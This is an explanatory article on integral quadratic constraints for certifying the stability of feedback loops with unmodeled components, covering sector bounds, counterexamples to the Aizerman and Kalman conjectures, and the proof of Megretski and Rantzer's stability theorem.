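# Integral quadratic constraints: certifying feedback systems that contain unmodeled components

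## Feedback loops with an unknown part, and what a stability certificate claims

Integral quadratic constraints (IQCs) belong to control theory, the mathematics of machines that measure and correct their own behavior. An IQC is an inequality, quadratic in a component's input and output signals, that the component is known to satisfy even though nobody has an exact model of it. Engineers combine these inequalities with an exact model of the rest of the machine and try to prove that the feedback loop is stable, meaning that outside disturbances cannot build up in it without limit. A computer usually searches for the proof.

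Engineers need such proofs because of how they design controllers. They use the simplest adequate model, usually a linear one, and then check the design in simulations and experiments, each of which covers one set of circumstances. *Nonlinear Control Theory 2017* (2017), a set of course slides from LTH, Lund University's engineering faculty, gives the example of a servo (a motor-driven positioning device) with friction and an actuator of limited strength. Simulations show a stable loop, and a classical theorem proves it stable. But the model contains no delay, so neither result applies if the controller issues its commands a little late.

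### One loop, taken apart

A controller holds an electric motor at a set speed, and y is the deviation from that speed. The controller sends the amplifier a command for the voltage v₁ = −ky, where k is a fixed number. The amplifier saturates, meaning that it can't deliver a voltage larger than some limit in either direction. In units where the limit is 1, its output is sat(v₁), which equals v₁ when |v₁| ≤ 1, +1 when v₁ > 1, and −1 when v₁ < −1. For slow changes of voltage, the motor follows a linear differential equation, M, that its manufacturer has measured. For fast changes, the shaft twists and the mounting vibrates, and no model describes these effects. However, the real motor differs from M at each frequency by at most a known fraction W, which might be 0.1 for slow changes and more than 1 for fast ones.

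Now write the real motor's response as y = M(u₁ + u₂). Here u₁ is the voltage that the amplifier delivers, and u₂ is a fictitious extra voltage that makes up for the error of the model. The bound on the error amounts to u₂ = δ(v₂) with v₂ = Wu₁, where δ is some unknown stable linear system that amplifies at no frequency. Substituting for y leaves four equations:

v₁ = −kM(u₁ + u₂), v₂ = Wu₁

u₁ = sat(v₁), u₂ = δ(v₂)

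The upper line is the nominal system, G, which contains only known, linear operations that do not change with time. The lower line is the uncertain component, Δ. The same split applies to an aircraft, where an elevator with limited deflection replaces the amplifier and the bending of the fuselage replaces the shaft.

Megretski and Rantzer (1995), in *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, call the components in Δ "troublemaking", and Δ can contain any number of them. In their example, it contains a saturation and a delay of unknown length. If Δ is a single memoryless nonlinearity, whose output at any instant depends only on the input at that instant, the loop is a Lur'e system. A Lur'e system is absolutely stable if it is stable for every nonlinearity in a given class.

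### Gain, well-posedness and stability

The energy of a signal is the integral of its square over time, and its size is the square root of the energy. The gain of a component is the largest ratio of output size to input size over all inputs of finite energy. Saturation has gain 1 because it passes small signals unchanged and makes large ones smaller.

A linear time-invariant system has a transfer function G(s), which here is always a ratio of polynomials. Its value at s = jω, where j is the imaginary unit, is the frequency response. When a sine wave of frequency ω enters a stable system, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, scaled by the magnitude of G(jω) and shifted by its angle. The controlled plant in Megretski and Rantzer's example has the transfer function s²/(s³ + 2s² + 2s + 1). At ω = 1 this equals (1 + j)/2, so the output's amplitude is about 71% of the input's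 and its phase is 45 degrees ahead. The gain is the peak magnitude over all frequencies, about 0.73. No input of finite energy produces an output more than about 0.73 times as large. The gain depends on how signal size is measured. Jönsson (2001), in *Lecture Notes on Integral Quadratic Constraints*, points out that if size means peak magnitude, the gain is the integral of the absolute value of the system's impulse response.

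A component is causal if its output at any time depends only on its input up to that time. Physical components are causal, but a model that joins two causal components in a loop may not describe any physical system. Jönsson gives several examples. In one, a first-order linear system in feedback with a quadratic nonlinearity reduces to ẋ = x² + 1, whose solution from x(0) = 0 is tan t. This solution reaches infinity after π/2 seconds and can't be continued past that point. In another, closing the loop around a delay produces an output equal to the input a fixed time in the future.

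A loop is well-posed if every disturbance leads to exactly one set of internal signals, and these signals exist for all time and depend causally on the disturbance. For most models this is easy to check. It is harder when a signal travels round the loop instantaneously, because the output y then appears on both sides of an algebraic equation. For example, the equation y = x + y has no solution unless x = 0. Guiver and Logemann (2025) treat this case at length in *Well-posedness of Lur'e systems with feedthrough*, and show by simple examples that assumptions which guarantee well-posedness without the instantaneous path may no longer do so when it is present. Even well-posed equations can mislead. Jönsson closes a loop around two constant gains, 1 and k, and the equations give an output of 1/(1 + k) times the input. If k is larger than 1 in absolute value, the slightest delay in the real circuit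 makes the output grow without bound.

Stability needs disturbances to act on. Let f and e be signals that enter the loop from outside, so that v = Gu + f and u = Δ(v) + e. Megretski and Rantzer call the loop stable if there is a constant C such that

∫₀ᵀ (|v|² + |u|²) dt ≤ C ∫₀ᵀ (|f|² + |e|²) dt

for every time T and every solution. The left side contains all the signals that pass between G and Δ, so none of them can grow unseen behind a well-behaved output. Because the integrals stop at T, the definition also covers a disturbance like an endless sine wave, whose total energy is infinite. For differential equations whose right-hand side grows at most in proportion to the state, Megretski and Rantzer prove that a bound of this kind, from disturbance to state, is equivalent to exponential stability: left alone, the state decays at least as fast as some exponential.

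The definition does not limit how large C can be, so a loop with C equal to a million counts as stable, even though it would be unacceptable in an aircraft. To limit the size of the response, engineers have to bound a particular gain, such as the gain from wind gusts to pitch angle. Such a bound is a stronger claim than stability and requires a separate test.

### What an engineer can know about a nonlinearity

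The amplifier's exact curve may vary from one unit to the next, but some facts hold for all of them. A function φ is sector-bounded, in the sector [α, β], if its graph lies between the lines αv and βv. As a formula this is

(φ(v) − αv)(βv − φ(v)) ≥ 0 for all v,

which is already quadratic in the input v and the output φ(v). Integrate it over time and the result is an IQC, as Scholl (2026), in *A Lyapunov-Based Perspective on Absolute Stability*, notes. A function is slope-restricted if all its chords, the straight lines between two points of the graph, have slopes between α and β. For a function with φ(0) = 0 this implies the sector bound, since chords through the origin are among the chords.

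Saturation lies in the sector [0, 1] and has slopes in [0, 1]. The same is true of two functions that neural networks apply to their internal signals: tanh, a smooth version of saturation, and ReLU, which passes positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The function v·sin²v is also in the sector [0, 1], but it swings between the sector's two boundary lines ever more steeply as v grows, so its slope has no bound. An argument that uses only the sector must cover such functions too, so it gives weaker results than one that also uses the slope bound.

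The lower bound is zero because the harder a controller drives a saturating amplifier, the smaller the ratio of delivered to requested voltage, and in the limit the loop behaves as if it had no feedback. The sector [0, 1] contains the zero function, so G must be stable without Δ. If the input never exceeds 10, saturation stays in the narrower sector [0.1, 1]. According to Scholl, the main advantage of arguments based on Lyapunov functions is that they can use such a local sector to prove stability for starting points in a region around equilibrium.

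### Lyapunov functions and matrix inequalities

A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state of a system, much as energy does. It is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decreases along every trajectory. If V also tends to infinity as the state moves infinitely far from the equilibrium, every trajectory converges to the equilibrium. Barbashin and Krasovsky proved this in 1952, and *The birth of the global stability theory* (Kuznetsov, Lobachev and colleagues, 2021) repeats their example of why the last condition matters. The function x₂² + x₁²/(1 + x₁²) flattens out for large x₁, so a state can move ever farther in that direction while V keeps decreasing, and the system in the example has a domain of instability.

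For a linear system ẋ = Ax, the natural candidate is V = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix. Its rate of change is xᵀ(AᵀP + PA)x, so V is a Lyapunov function when P is positive definite (xᵀPx > 0 for every nonzero x) and AᵀP + PA is negative definite. Lyapunov showed around 1890 that such a P exists exactly when the system is stable. Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues call this requirement on P the first linear matrix inequality (LMI) in the analysis of dynamical systems in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory* (1994). An LMI requires a symmetric matrix whose entries are affine in some unknowns (a constant plus multiples of the unknowns) to be positive or negative definite, or semidefinite if zero is allowed.

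A semidefinite program (SDP) minimizes a linear function of the unknowns subject to LMIs. For example, an SDP might minimize x subject to the matrix with rows (1, x) and (x, 1) being positive semidefinite. This holds exactly when x is between −1 and 1, so the minimum is −1. Larger SDPs are tractable because they are convex. The average of two solutions of an LMI is also a solution, so a search cannot get stuck at a point that is best only among its neighbors. Up to numerical tolerance, a solver either finds a solution or shows that none exists.

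The theory then developed in two largely separate traditions, one centered on the Soviet Union and the other in the West. In 1944 Lur'e and Postnikov used Lyapunov functions to study control systems with a nonlinear actuator, but they had to check the resulting inequalities by hand, which limited them to systems of second or third order. Popov's criterion of 1959, first published in Romanian, replaced the hand calculation with a condition on the frequency response. Kuznetsov and colleagues report that the control theorist Mark Aizerman doubted the criterion and assigned a young researcher, Rosenwasser, to find the gap, but Rosenwasser found it valid. In 1962 Yakubovich connected Popov's condition with the existence of a Lyapunov function, and in the 1970s he introduced integral quadratic constraints under that name. In the West, *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback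 systems Part one* (Zames, 1966) derived stability from the relation between inputs and outputs alone, and Willems then interpreted such results in terms of stored energy. Megretski, who came from Yakubovich's group in St Petersburg, began to merge the traditions as a postdoctoral researcher in Stockholm in 1992. The standard reference is Megretski and Rantzer's *System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints* (1997), the journal version of their 1995 report. By then there were efficient solvers for linear matrix inequalities (LMIs), based on algorithms that Nesterov and Nemirovskii had developed in 1988.

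### What passing and failing mean

A certificate is an implication: if Δ belongs to the class that the constraints describe, and G passes the matching test, then the loop is stable, and so is every other loop made of this G and a member of the class. This is usually called robust stability. No number of simulations can establish it, because the class is infinite. The calculation does not check whether Δ belongs to the class. For example, an amplifier whose output lags behind its input is not memoryless, so a proof that assumes a memoryless function in a sector does not apply to it.

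When G fails the test, we cannot conclude whether the loop is stable without a further theorem. In Megretski and Rantzer's example with no delay in the loop, the circle and Popov criteria both fail at a controller gain of k = 10, although the loop is stable. The circle criterion, which uses only the sector bound, proves stability for k up to about 8.12. Popov's criterion also uses the fact that the saturation curve does not change with time, and proves stability up to 8.90. A result by Zames and Falb uses the curve's slope restriction and symmetry to prove stability for every positive k.

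For a loop with an unknown delay, the crudest stability test requires the product of the gains around the loop to be less than 1, which gives k below about 1.37. Megretski and Rantzer call this bound conservative because it doesn't use any limit on the delay. If the delay has no limit, though, the bound cannot be improved, because at any larger k some delay causes a sustained oscillation. Conservatism, the gap between what a test can certify and what is true, can come from the description of Δ or from the solver. Here it comes from leaving the delay limit out of the description of Δ, so a better solver would not remove it.

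Some theorems allow a conclusion to be drawn from a failed test. Megretski and Rantzer, for example, state that if no nonnegatively weighted combination of the available IQCs passes the test, then some bounded operator satisfies all of those IQCs and destabilizes the loop. That operator need not resemble a physical component such as an amplifier or a shaft.

Evidence about the method comes in several kinds. A single loop that oscillates where a conjecture predicted stability is a counterexample, and it refutes the conjecture. A proof establishes a general claim for all loops that meet its assumptions. When the true stability limit or convergence rate is known by other means, comparing it with the certified figure measures the conservatism directly. Computations on simulated loops show whether a test is computationally practical and how much it certifies on the loops tried. Only tests on a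 physical plant provide evidence about whether the amplifier and the shaft belong to the assumed class.

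## Counterexamples: stability for every linear gain does not carry over to nonlinear feedback

A feedback loop that is stable for every constant gain in a range can still be unstable with a nonlinear component whose gain stays in that range. In the motor loop, the saturating amplifier always delivers between 0 and 1 times the commanded voltage. One could replace it with a constant gain k and use routine algebra to check that the resulting linear loop is stable for every k between 0 and 1. Two false conjectures from the middle of the twentieth century made precise the plausible inference that a loop passing all these checks must also be stable with the amplifier.

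### The conjectures of Aizerman and Kalman

Write the Lur'e system as

ẋ = Ax + bφ(σ), σ = cᵀx, φ(0) = 0,

where the state x has n components, and n is the order of the system. Suppose that every solution of the linear system ẋ = (A + kbcᵀ)x decays to zero, for every constant k between k₁ and k₂. In 1949 Aizerman conjectured that the nonlinear system is then globally asymptotically stable, meaning that zero is a stable equilibrium and every solution converges to it, whenever

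k₁ < φ(σ)/σ < k₂ for all σ ≠ 0.

This is a sector condition. Kalman's conjecture of 1957 draws the same conclusion from a condition on the slope, k₁ < φ′(σ) < k₂. The slope condition is stricter, so Kalman's conjecture covers fewer functions and is harder to refute.

*Coexistence of hidden attractors and multistability in counterexamples to the Kalman conjecture* (Kuznetsov, Kuznetsova et al., 2019) traces Aizerman's question to earlier work on steam engines. In 1877 Vyshnegradsky worked out when an engine with a Watt governor is stable, but critics objected that his linear model left out dry friction. In 1944 Andronov and Maier proved that his conditions guarantee global stability even with friction included. After a seminar discussed their result, Aizerman asked whether stability for every linear gain carries over to nonlinear feedback in general. Kalman, who did not know of Aizerman's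 work, called the conclusion that it carries over "intuitively clear".

A standard engineering approximation also supports the conjectures. The describing function method assumes that an oscillation is a pure sine wave, σ = a cos θ, and ignores the harmonics that φ adds. It then replaces φ with the gain

N(a) = ∫φ(a cos θ) cos θ dθ / (a ∫cos²θ dθ),

with both integrals over one period. N(a) is a weighted average of φ(σ)/σ, so it lies between k₁ and k₂. But a linear loop can only sustain an oscillation at a gain where it is on the edge of instability, and by assumption there is no such gain between k₁ and k₂. The method therefore predicts that no system covered by Aizerman's conjecture oscillates, as Kuznetsov and Leonov point out in their slides *Hidden oscillations*, who add that counterexamples are well known.

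### Why stable gains can combine into an unstable loop

Along any solution, φ(σ(t)) equals k(t)σ(t) for some k(t) between k₁ and k₂. At each instant the loop obeys a stable linear equation, but that equation changes with k(t), and the conjectures do not include the effect of these changes.

The solutions of the recursion yₙ₊₁ = t·yₙ − 0.9yₙ₋₁ decay for any constant t between −1.9 and 1.9, but they can grow when t varies. If t alternates between 1.7 and −1.7, starting from y₀ = 0 and y₁ = 1, the next values are 1.7, −3.79, −7.97 and 16.97, and the solution eventually grows about 4.5-fold every two steps. Each constant t has its own quadratic Lyapunov function, which decreases as long as t stays the same. When t changes, a different function applies, and its value at the current state may be higher.

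A nonlinearity can generate such a sequence by itself. Citro, Petrillo and Sornette (2026), in *Chaos without Local Spectral Instability in a Kicked Oscillator*, study a damped oscillator that receives a kick at regular intervals, with a strength that depends on its position. Just before each kick the position obeys

yₙ₊₁ = 1.7076 sin yₙ − 0.9yₙ₋₁ + 1.885.

With its state measured from the equilibrium, this is a discrete-time Lur'e system. The slope of the nonlinearity stays between −1.7076 and 1.7076, inside the range of stable gains, and the equilibrium is unique and stable. If Kalman's conjecture held in discrete time, every solution would converge to this equilibrium. However, some solutions are chaotic, meaning that they never settle down and neighboring ones separate exponentially. A computer-assisted proof that keeps track of rounding errors establishes that these chaotic solutions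 exist. The evidence that they also attract other solutions is numerical, but the refutation does not depend on it.

To isolate the role of ordering, Citro and colleagues then recorded 200,000 of the matrices that describe how a small perturbation changes from one step to the next, and multiplied them in three different orders. The perturbation grew by about 11% per step in the original order and by about 20% in random order. When they sorted the matrices by slope, which put similar ones next to each other, it shrank by about 5% per step, the rate expected from the individual matrices.

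### The orders for which the conjectures hold

Malkin, Erugin and Krasovsky settled Aizerman's conjecture for second-order continuous-time systems in 1952. According to Kuznetsov, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexamples to the Kalman Conjectures*, it is true for these systems except in a special case where solutions tend to infinity. Pliss published counterexamples for third-order systems in 1958. Leonov, Kuznetsov and Bragin (2010), in *On problems of Aizerman and Kalman*, credit Pliss with an analytical method for detecting periodic oscillations in such systems, and use a generalized version of it to find new counterexamples.

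Kalman's conjecture holds for orders two and three. The result has practical value, since many mechanical models are that small. It also covers Megretski and Rantzer's saturating loop without delay, which has order three and is stable for every positive linear gain. From order four on, Kalman's conjecture is false. (One fourth-order counterexample is enough for all higher orders, because adding stable components that do not interact with the loop raises the order without removing the oscillation.)

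In discrete time, Kalman's conjecture holds only for systems of order one. For these systems, the conjecture reduces to the fact that iterating a function whose slope is everywhere smaller than 1 in magnitude brings any two solutions closer together at each step.

Under extra assumptions about the linear part, stability for every linear gain can guarantee stability for nonlinear feedback. *Robust Stability Analysis of Positive Lure System with Neural Network Feedback* (2025) relies on the fact that Aizerman's conjecture holds for positive systems, including those with several inputs and outputs. A positive system's states stay nonnegative if they start nonnegative.

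### A fourth-order counterexample to Kalman's conjecture

Fitts reported the first counterexamples in 1966, from computer simulations of a fourth-order system with the nonlinearity 10σ³ and a damping parameter β between 0.01 and 0.75. In 1988 Barabanov showed that the reported results were wrong for β above 0.572. He offered an analytical construction instead, but other mathematicians found gaps in it. In 1996 Bernat and Llibre constructed counterexamples with nonlinearities close to saturation, partly numerically. Leonov, Kuznetsov and Bragin confirmed some of Fitts's examples in 2010 and gave a smooth counterexample with φ = tanh.

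The 2019 paper by Kuznetsov and colleagues uses Fitts's linear part with β = 0.03. Its matrices, with the entries worked out, are

A = [0, 1, 0, 0; 0, 0, 1, 0; 0, 0, 0, 1; −0.98191881, −0.121308, −2.0254, −0.12],

b = (0, 0, 0, 1)ᵀ, c = (0, 0, −1, 0)ᵀ,

where semicolons separate the rows of A. The nonlinearity is φ(σ) = tanh(σ/0.01), a smooth function that rises steeply from −1 to 1. Its slope is always positive and never exceeds 100. The linear system is stable for every k above about −0.043, so Kalman's hypothesis holds with room to spare. Nevertheless, from the state

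x(0) = (0.625216695745867, 3.73239217905780, 0, −3.47341560599714)

the solution settles into a permanent oscillation. The negative of this state leads to its mirror image. A third, smaller oscillation starts from (−2.11395731851229, 0.663680374961913, 0.891701229667371, 0.279201499188914).

Guessing would not find these states, so the researchers first replaced tanh with the sign function, which equals −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Between switches, the equations are then linear with a constant input and can be solved exactly, so the researchers looked for a switching point to which the solution returns. They then changed the sign function into tanh(σ/0.01) in small steps. They started each simulation where the previous one had ended so that the solution could follow the oscillation as it changed shape.

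Finally, in simulations started from a grid of points around each oscillation, the solutions returned to it. This is strong numerical evidence but not a proof. For the same loop, the describing function method wrongly predicts no oscillation, and Popov's criterion is inconclusive because its inequality fails at low frequencies.

### Constructing a counterexample in discrete time

In discrete time, counterexamples require no numerical integration. Seiler and Carrasco (2020), in *Construction of Periodic Counterexamples to the Discrete-Time Kalman Conjecture*, choose the oscillation first and then look for a nonlinearity that sustains it. One of their examples has the linear part

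yₙ₊₁ = 1.8yₙ − 0.81yₙ₋₁ + uₙ, with feedback uₙ = −φ(yₙ).

With φ(y) = ky the loop is stable for every k from 0 up to 3.61.

The construction starts with a periodic input, for example uₙ = cos(60°·n), which repeats every six steps. The linear part's output y is a cosine with the same period, here with amplitude 1.099 and a lag of 169.6 degrees. One period therefore gives six values of u and six of y.

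The second step is to check whether a single function could produce these values. It must satisfy φ(yₙ) = −uₙ at all six points. An increasing function through the points exists exactly when (yᵢ − yₗ)(uᵢ − uₗ) ≤ 0 for every pair, so that a larger y never goes with a smaller −u. If the lag were exactly 180 degrees, the points would lie on a straight line and φ would be an ordinary gain. But φ only has to fit six points, and a small change in the lag does not alter their order. Seiler and Carrasco prove that for a period of T steps the lag may differ from 180 degrees by up to 180/T degrees. Here T = 6, so the limit is 30 degrees, and the lag differs from 180 degrees by 10.4.

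Third, we limit the slope. A function with slopes between 0 and k around the linear part G is equivalent to an increasing function around G + 1/k, so the same phase test applies to G + 1/k. As k decreases, the difference from 180 degrees grows, reaching 30 degrees at k = 1.3575. The six steps at that value are as follows.

| n | yₙ | φ(yₙ) = −uₙ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0808 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.3683 | −0.5 |
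| 2 | 0.7125 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.0808 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.3683 | 0.5 |
| 5 | −0.7125 | −0.5 |

The fourth step is to connect the points with straight lines, in order of increasing y, and keep φ constant beyond the outermost two. The result is a staircase through the origin whose slopes alternate between 1.3575 and 0. One can check the oscillation by hand. For instance, y₂ = 1.8 × (−0.3683) − 0.81 × (−1.0808) + 0.5 = 0.7125.

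This loop is also unstable under the energy definition. A brief disturbance can put it on the cycle, and the energy of its signals then grows without limit. The disturbance's energy stays fixed, so no constant C can bound the signal energy in terms of the disturbance energy.

The slope of 1.3575 is well under half of the 3.61 that the linear test allows. If φ need not be symmetric about the origin, a seven-step cycle lowers the slope of the counterexample to 1.3028373. This case also requires adding a small constant to the input, because the seven points do not produce a function through the origin. A search based on the result of Zames and Falb proves stability up to a slope of 1.3028317, so the true limit for this loop lies between that and 1.3028373. The two bounds need not be this close for other loops, because *Existence of stable Lur'e systems for which the O'Shea-Zames-Falb stability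 test fails* (Kharitenko, 2026) gives a stable loop that the Zames–Falb test cannot certify.

### Hidden oscillations

All three loops have a single equilibrium, and it is stable. In the staircase example, φ is a linear gain as long as y stays between −0.3683 and 0.3683, so small disturbances from rest die out, as the linear analysis predicts.

In 2009, Leonov and Kuznetsov introduced a distinction that explains the difficulty. An attractor is a set of states that draws in nearby solutions, and its basin is the set of starting points from which solutions reach it. The attractor is self-excited if its basin includes points arbitrarily close to some equilibrium, and hidden otherwise. A self-excited oscillation is easy to find by starting a solution near an unstable equilibrium and following it, but this procedure cannot find a hidden one. *Hidden attractors in dynamical systems*, a survey by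 Leonov and Kuznetsov, reports that research on these conjectures in the 1950s and 1960s led to the discovery of hidden oscillations in control systems.

A hidden attractor can still attract many starting points. Citro and colleagues simulated their oscillator from an 81 × 81 grid of starting points in a square around the equilibrium. About 45% led to the equilibrium, 37% to chaos and 18% to periodic oscillations. Five points chosen at random from that square would all lead to the equilibrium only about 2% of the time, but points close enough to the equilibrium would always lead to it.

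A thorough search takes many more simulations in higher dimensions. A grid with ten values for each of four state variables takes 10,000, and it can still miss a basin that is small or outside the grid. Finding one oscillation does not rule out others. *Coexisting chaotic and periodic attractors in a counterexample to the Kalman conjecture* (2022) describes a variant of Fitts's system with two hidden chaotic attractors and two hidden periodic ones beside a single stable equilibrium. Simulation can also suggest oscillations that do not exist, as when Fitts reported some at values of β for which Barabanov later rejected them.

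### From an unsound test to a sound one

Because these loops exist, checking every linear gain cannot prove that a loop of order four or higher is stable. The test is still useful for rejecting designs, because the constant gains belong to the class and one unstable gain rules out absolute stability. A loop that passes the test may still be stable, but the counterexamples do not show what else to check.

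For the kicked oscillator, Citro and colleagues prove that if the slope of the kick function stays below 0.1 in magnitude, every solution converges to the same equilibrium. This sound test applies to any differentiable kick function, not only the sine. The proof measures the distance between two solutions with a single quadratic expression, 0.9u² + v², where u is the difference between their previous positions and v is the difference between their current positions. Every slope within this limit shrinks the expression, so the order in which the slopes occur no longer matters.

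The linear test would accept slopes up to 1.9. In simulations with the sine function, attractors other than a stable equilibrium appear only when the maximum slope exceeds about 0.36, and chaos appears only when it exceeds about 1.26. For this oscillator, the sound test's limit is probably too low by a factor of three or more, and the linear test's limit is too high by a factor of about five.

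## The stability theorem, its proof and a worked example

The sound test for the kicked oscillator relies on a bound on slopes. IQCs also cover components with no slope, such as a delay or a twisting shaft, because they restrict only an integral over all time.

### The constraint in the frequency domain

The Fourier transform v̂(jω) gives the amplitude and phase of each frequency ω in a signal v. By Parseval's theorem, the energy of v is the integral of |v̂(jω)|² over all frequencies, divided by 2π. The transform is convenient because G acts on each frequency separately, multiplying v̂(jω) by G(jω).

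Let u = Δ(v). For scalar signals, Δ satisfies the IQC defined by the multiplier Π if

∫ [Π₁₁|v̂|² + 2 Re(Π₁₂v̂\*û) + Π₂₂|û|²] dω ≥ 0

for every input v of finite energy. The star denotes the complex conjugate, and the integral runs over all frequencies. The coefficients are the entries of a matrix Π(jω) = [Π₁₁, Π₁₂; Π₁₂\*, Π₂₂], which may vary with frequency but must stay bounded. The matrix is Hermitian (equal to its own conjugate transpose), so the integrand is always a real number. If v and u have several components, the entries of Π become blocks and the formula keeps its form.

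The saturating amplifier lies in the sector [0, 1], so u(v − u) ≥ 0 at every instant. Doubling and integrating this inequality gives the IQC with the constant multiplier Π = [0, 1; 1, −2].

Megretski and Rantzer also describe an IQC as a virtual experiment in which one feeds a test signal v into Δ, passes v and the output u together through a fixed stable linear filter C, and measures the energy of the filter's two outputs. The IQC holds if the first output has at least as much energy as the second for every test signal. In matrix form, Π = C\*[1, 0; 0, −1]C. For the amplifier, the filter only has to form the signals v and v − 2u, because 4u(v − u) = v² − (v − 2u)². A filter with memory can also compare the output with past values of the input.

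### The theorem

Let G be stable, linear and time-invariant with a rational transfer function, and let Δ be causal with finite gain. By Megretski and Rantzer's theorem, the loop is stable if some multiplier Π meets three conditions:

1. The loop of G and τΔ is well-posed for every τ from 0 to 1.
2. τΔ satisfies the IQC defined by Π for every τ from 0 to 1.
3. For some ε > 0, Π₁₁|G|² + 2 Re(Π₁₂G\*) + Π₂₂ ≤ −ε at every frequency.

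Here τΔ is Δ with its output multiplied by τ. The loop is open at τ = 0 and is the loop of interest at τ = 1. The left side of the frequency inequality is the IQC's integrand evaluated at v̂ = Gû and divided by |û|². So G satisfies the reverse of Δ's inequality, with a margin.

Suppose a signal circulates in the loop with no disturbance, so that v = Gu and u = Δ(v). If the signal has finite energy and u is nonzero, the integral is nonnegative by the IQC but negative by the frequency inequality, so no such signal can exist. However, this argument does not cover the signals in an unstable loop, which grow and have infinite energy.

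*System Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints, Part II* (Rantzer and Megretski, 1997) gives an example of the gap. Let G(s) = 2/(s + 1) and let Δ be the identity, so that u = v. The loop obeys ẋ = −x + 2x = x and grows like eᵗ. Suppose the constraint requires v − Gu to have at least half the energy of u. The pair v = Gu violates it with a margin, because v − Gu is then zero. The identity satisfies it, because v − Gv is v passed through the filter (s − 1)/(s + 1), which changes phases but not energy. Both inequalities therefore hold at τ = 1, even though the loop is unstable.

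The theorem does not apply because the IQC fails for some smaller values of τ. At τ = ½, v − ½Gv is v passed through the filter s/(s + 1). This filter removes almost all of a slow signal, but the IQC requires the output to keep an eighth of the energy of v. The IQC fails for τ between about 0.37 and 0.77. The loop with gain τ obeys ẋ = (2τ − 1)x, so it loses stability at τ = ½, inside that interval.

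For most multipliers used in practice, it is enough to check the IQC at τ = 1. If Π₁₁ ≥ 0 and Π₂₂ ≤ 0 at every frequency, then τΔ satisfies the IQC for all τ from 0 to 1 whenever Δ does. The integral for τΔ is then a concave quadratic in τ that is nonnegative at τ = 0 and τ = 1, so it is also nonnegative in between. In the wire example, Π₂₂ = |G|² − ½ is 3.5 at frequency zero, so the condition on Π₂₂ fails.

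### The proof

The proof starts with a bound on finite-energy signals that is the same for every τ. Write ‖v‖ for the size of v, and σ(v, u) for the IQC's integral divided by 2π. Take any v of finite energy, let u = τΔ(v), and let f = v − Gu, which is the disturbance that would have to enter the loop to produce v. Then σ(v, u) ≥ 0 by the IQC, and σ(Gu, u) ≤ −ε‖u‖² by the frequency inequality. The pairs (v, u) and (Gu, u) differ only by f. Since Π is bounded, a small f can change σ only a little. For any η > 0 there is a constant c such that

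σ(v, u) ≤ σ(Gu, u) + c‖f‖² + η(‖Gu‖² + ‖u‖²).

If m₁₁ and m₁₂ are the peak magnitudes of Π₁₁ and Π₁₂, one can take c = m₁₁ + (m₁₁² + m₁₂²)/η. Choose η = ε/(2 + 2‖G‖²), where ‖G‖ is the gain of G. The last term is then at most half of ε‖u‖², which leaves

0 ≤ −(ε/2)‖u‖² + c‖f‖².

So ‖u‖ ≤ √(2c/ε)‖f‖. Since v = Gu + f, we have ‖v‖ ≤ c₀‖f‖, where c₀ = 1 + ‖G‖√(2c/ε) does not depend on τ.

The bound is not yet a proof of stability, because it assumes that v has finite energy. Suppose, however, that the loop is already known to be stable for some τ. Then every disturbance of finite energy produces a response of finite energy, and the bound applies to that response. What happens up to time T depends only on the disturbance up to time T, so the bound also holds for energies counted only up to T:

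‖v‖_T ≤ c₀‖v − τGΔ(v)‖_T.

Here v can be any signal whose energy up to each finite time is finite, even one that grows forever. Now change the factor from τ to τ′. The expression v − τGΔ(v) equals v − τ′GΔ(v) plus (τ′ − τ)GΔ(v), and therefore

‖v‖_T ≤ c₀‖v − τ′GΔ(v)‖_T + c₀‖G‖‖Δ‖|τ′ − τ|‖v‖_T.

If |τ′ − τ| is less than 1/(c₀‖G‖‖Δ‖), the coefficient of the last ‖v‖_T is less than 1. Moving that term to the left side bounds v in terms of the disturbance, so the loop with τ′ is stable too.

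The new bound has a larger constant than c₀. However, the loop with τ′ is now known to be stable, so its responses have finite energy and the first part of the proof gives the constant c₀ again. The same constant permits the same step length each time, so repeated steps reach τ = 1.

At τ = 0 the loop is open and v = f, so the system is stable. Repeating the step a finite number of times leads to τ = 1. Mathematicians call such a continuous deformation of one problem into another a homotopy. In Megretski and Rantzer's example with controller gain k = 1, the linear part has a gain of about 0.73 and the saturation has a gain of 1. Then c₀ can be 1/(1 − 0.73), or about 3.7, and the steps can be about 0.37 long, so three are enough. An engineer who uses the theorem does not need to carry out these steps.

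The margin matters in arguments of this kind. In *A homotopy theorem for incremental stability*, Chaffey, Kharitenko and colleagues (2024) consider the component −arctan(x) in negative feedback with a gain of 1. A change in this component's input always produces a smaller change in its output, but for small signals the ratio of the two comes arbitrarily close to 1, so there is no margin. In the closed loop, a pulse of height 0.001 produces a response of height 0.14, and the ratio of response height to pulse height grows without limit as the pulse gets smaller.

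### Why multipliers no longer have to be causal

Before this proof, researchers usually used multipliers to prove stability through the passivity theorem, which uses the energy accumulated up to each finite time T. They inserted the multiplier M, an artificial filter, into the loop together with its inverse, so that a surplus of positivity in the nonlinear part could make up for a deficit in the linear part. The theorem requires everything in the loop to be causal, but many useful multipliers depend on future values of the signal, and using only causal ones severely restricts the available phase shifts.

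Carrasco, Heath and Lanzon (2011), in *Factorization of multipliers in passivity and IQC analysis*, describe Zames and Falb's remedy, which is to split the multiplier into a product M = M₋M₊. The factor M₊ and its inverse must be causal with finite gain, and M₋ and its inverse must have the same properties when time runs backward. One can then distribute the factors around the loop so that every part is causal. The argument works only for multipliers that can be split this way.

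The homotopy proof truncates signals at time T only when it treats the loop's response to a disturbance, which is causal because the loop is well-posed. It evaluates the IQC only on untruncated signals of finite energy, so the multiplier can be noncausal and does not have to be factored.

It is less clear how much this adds to what engineers can certify. Megretski and Rantzer considered the known factorization conditions far too restrictive for systems with several inputs and outputs. But Carrasco and colleagues proved that the factors exist anyway for many standard classes of nonlinearities. They exist if the class contains some positive constant gain, as the sector [0, 1] does, and M is rational and bounded with a bounded inverse. In some cases, a small constant must first be added to M, which does no harm. As of 2011, they knew of no significantly wider class of multipliers that took advantage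 of dropping the factorization requirement. For the saturating amplifier, then, the two methods can certify the same loops, but the newer one doesn't require checking the factorization.

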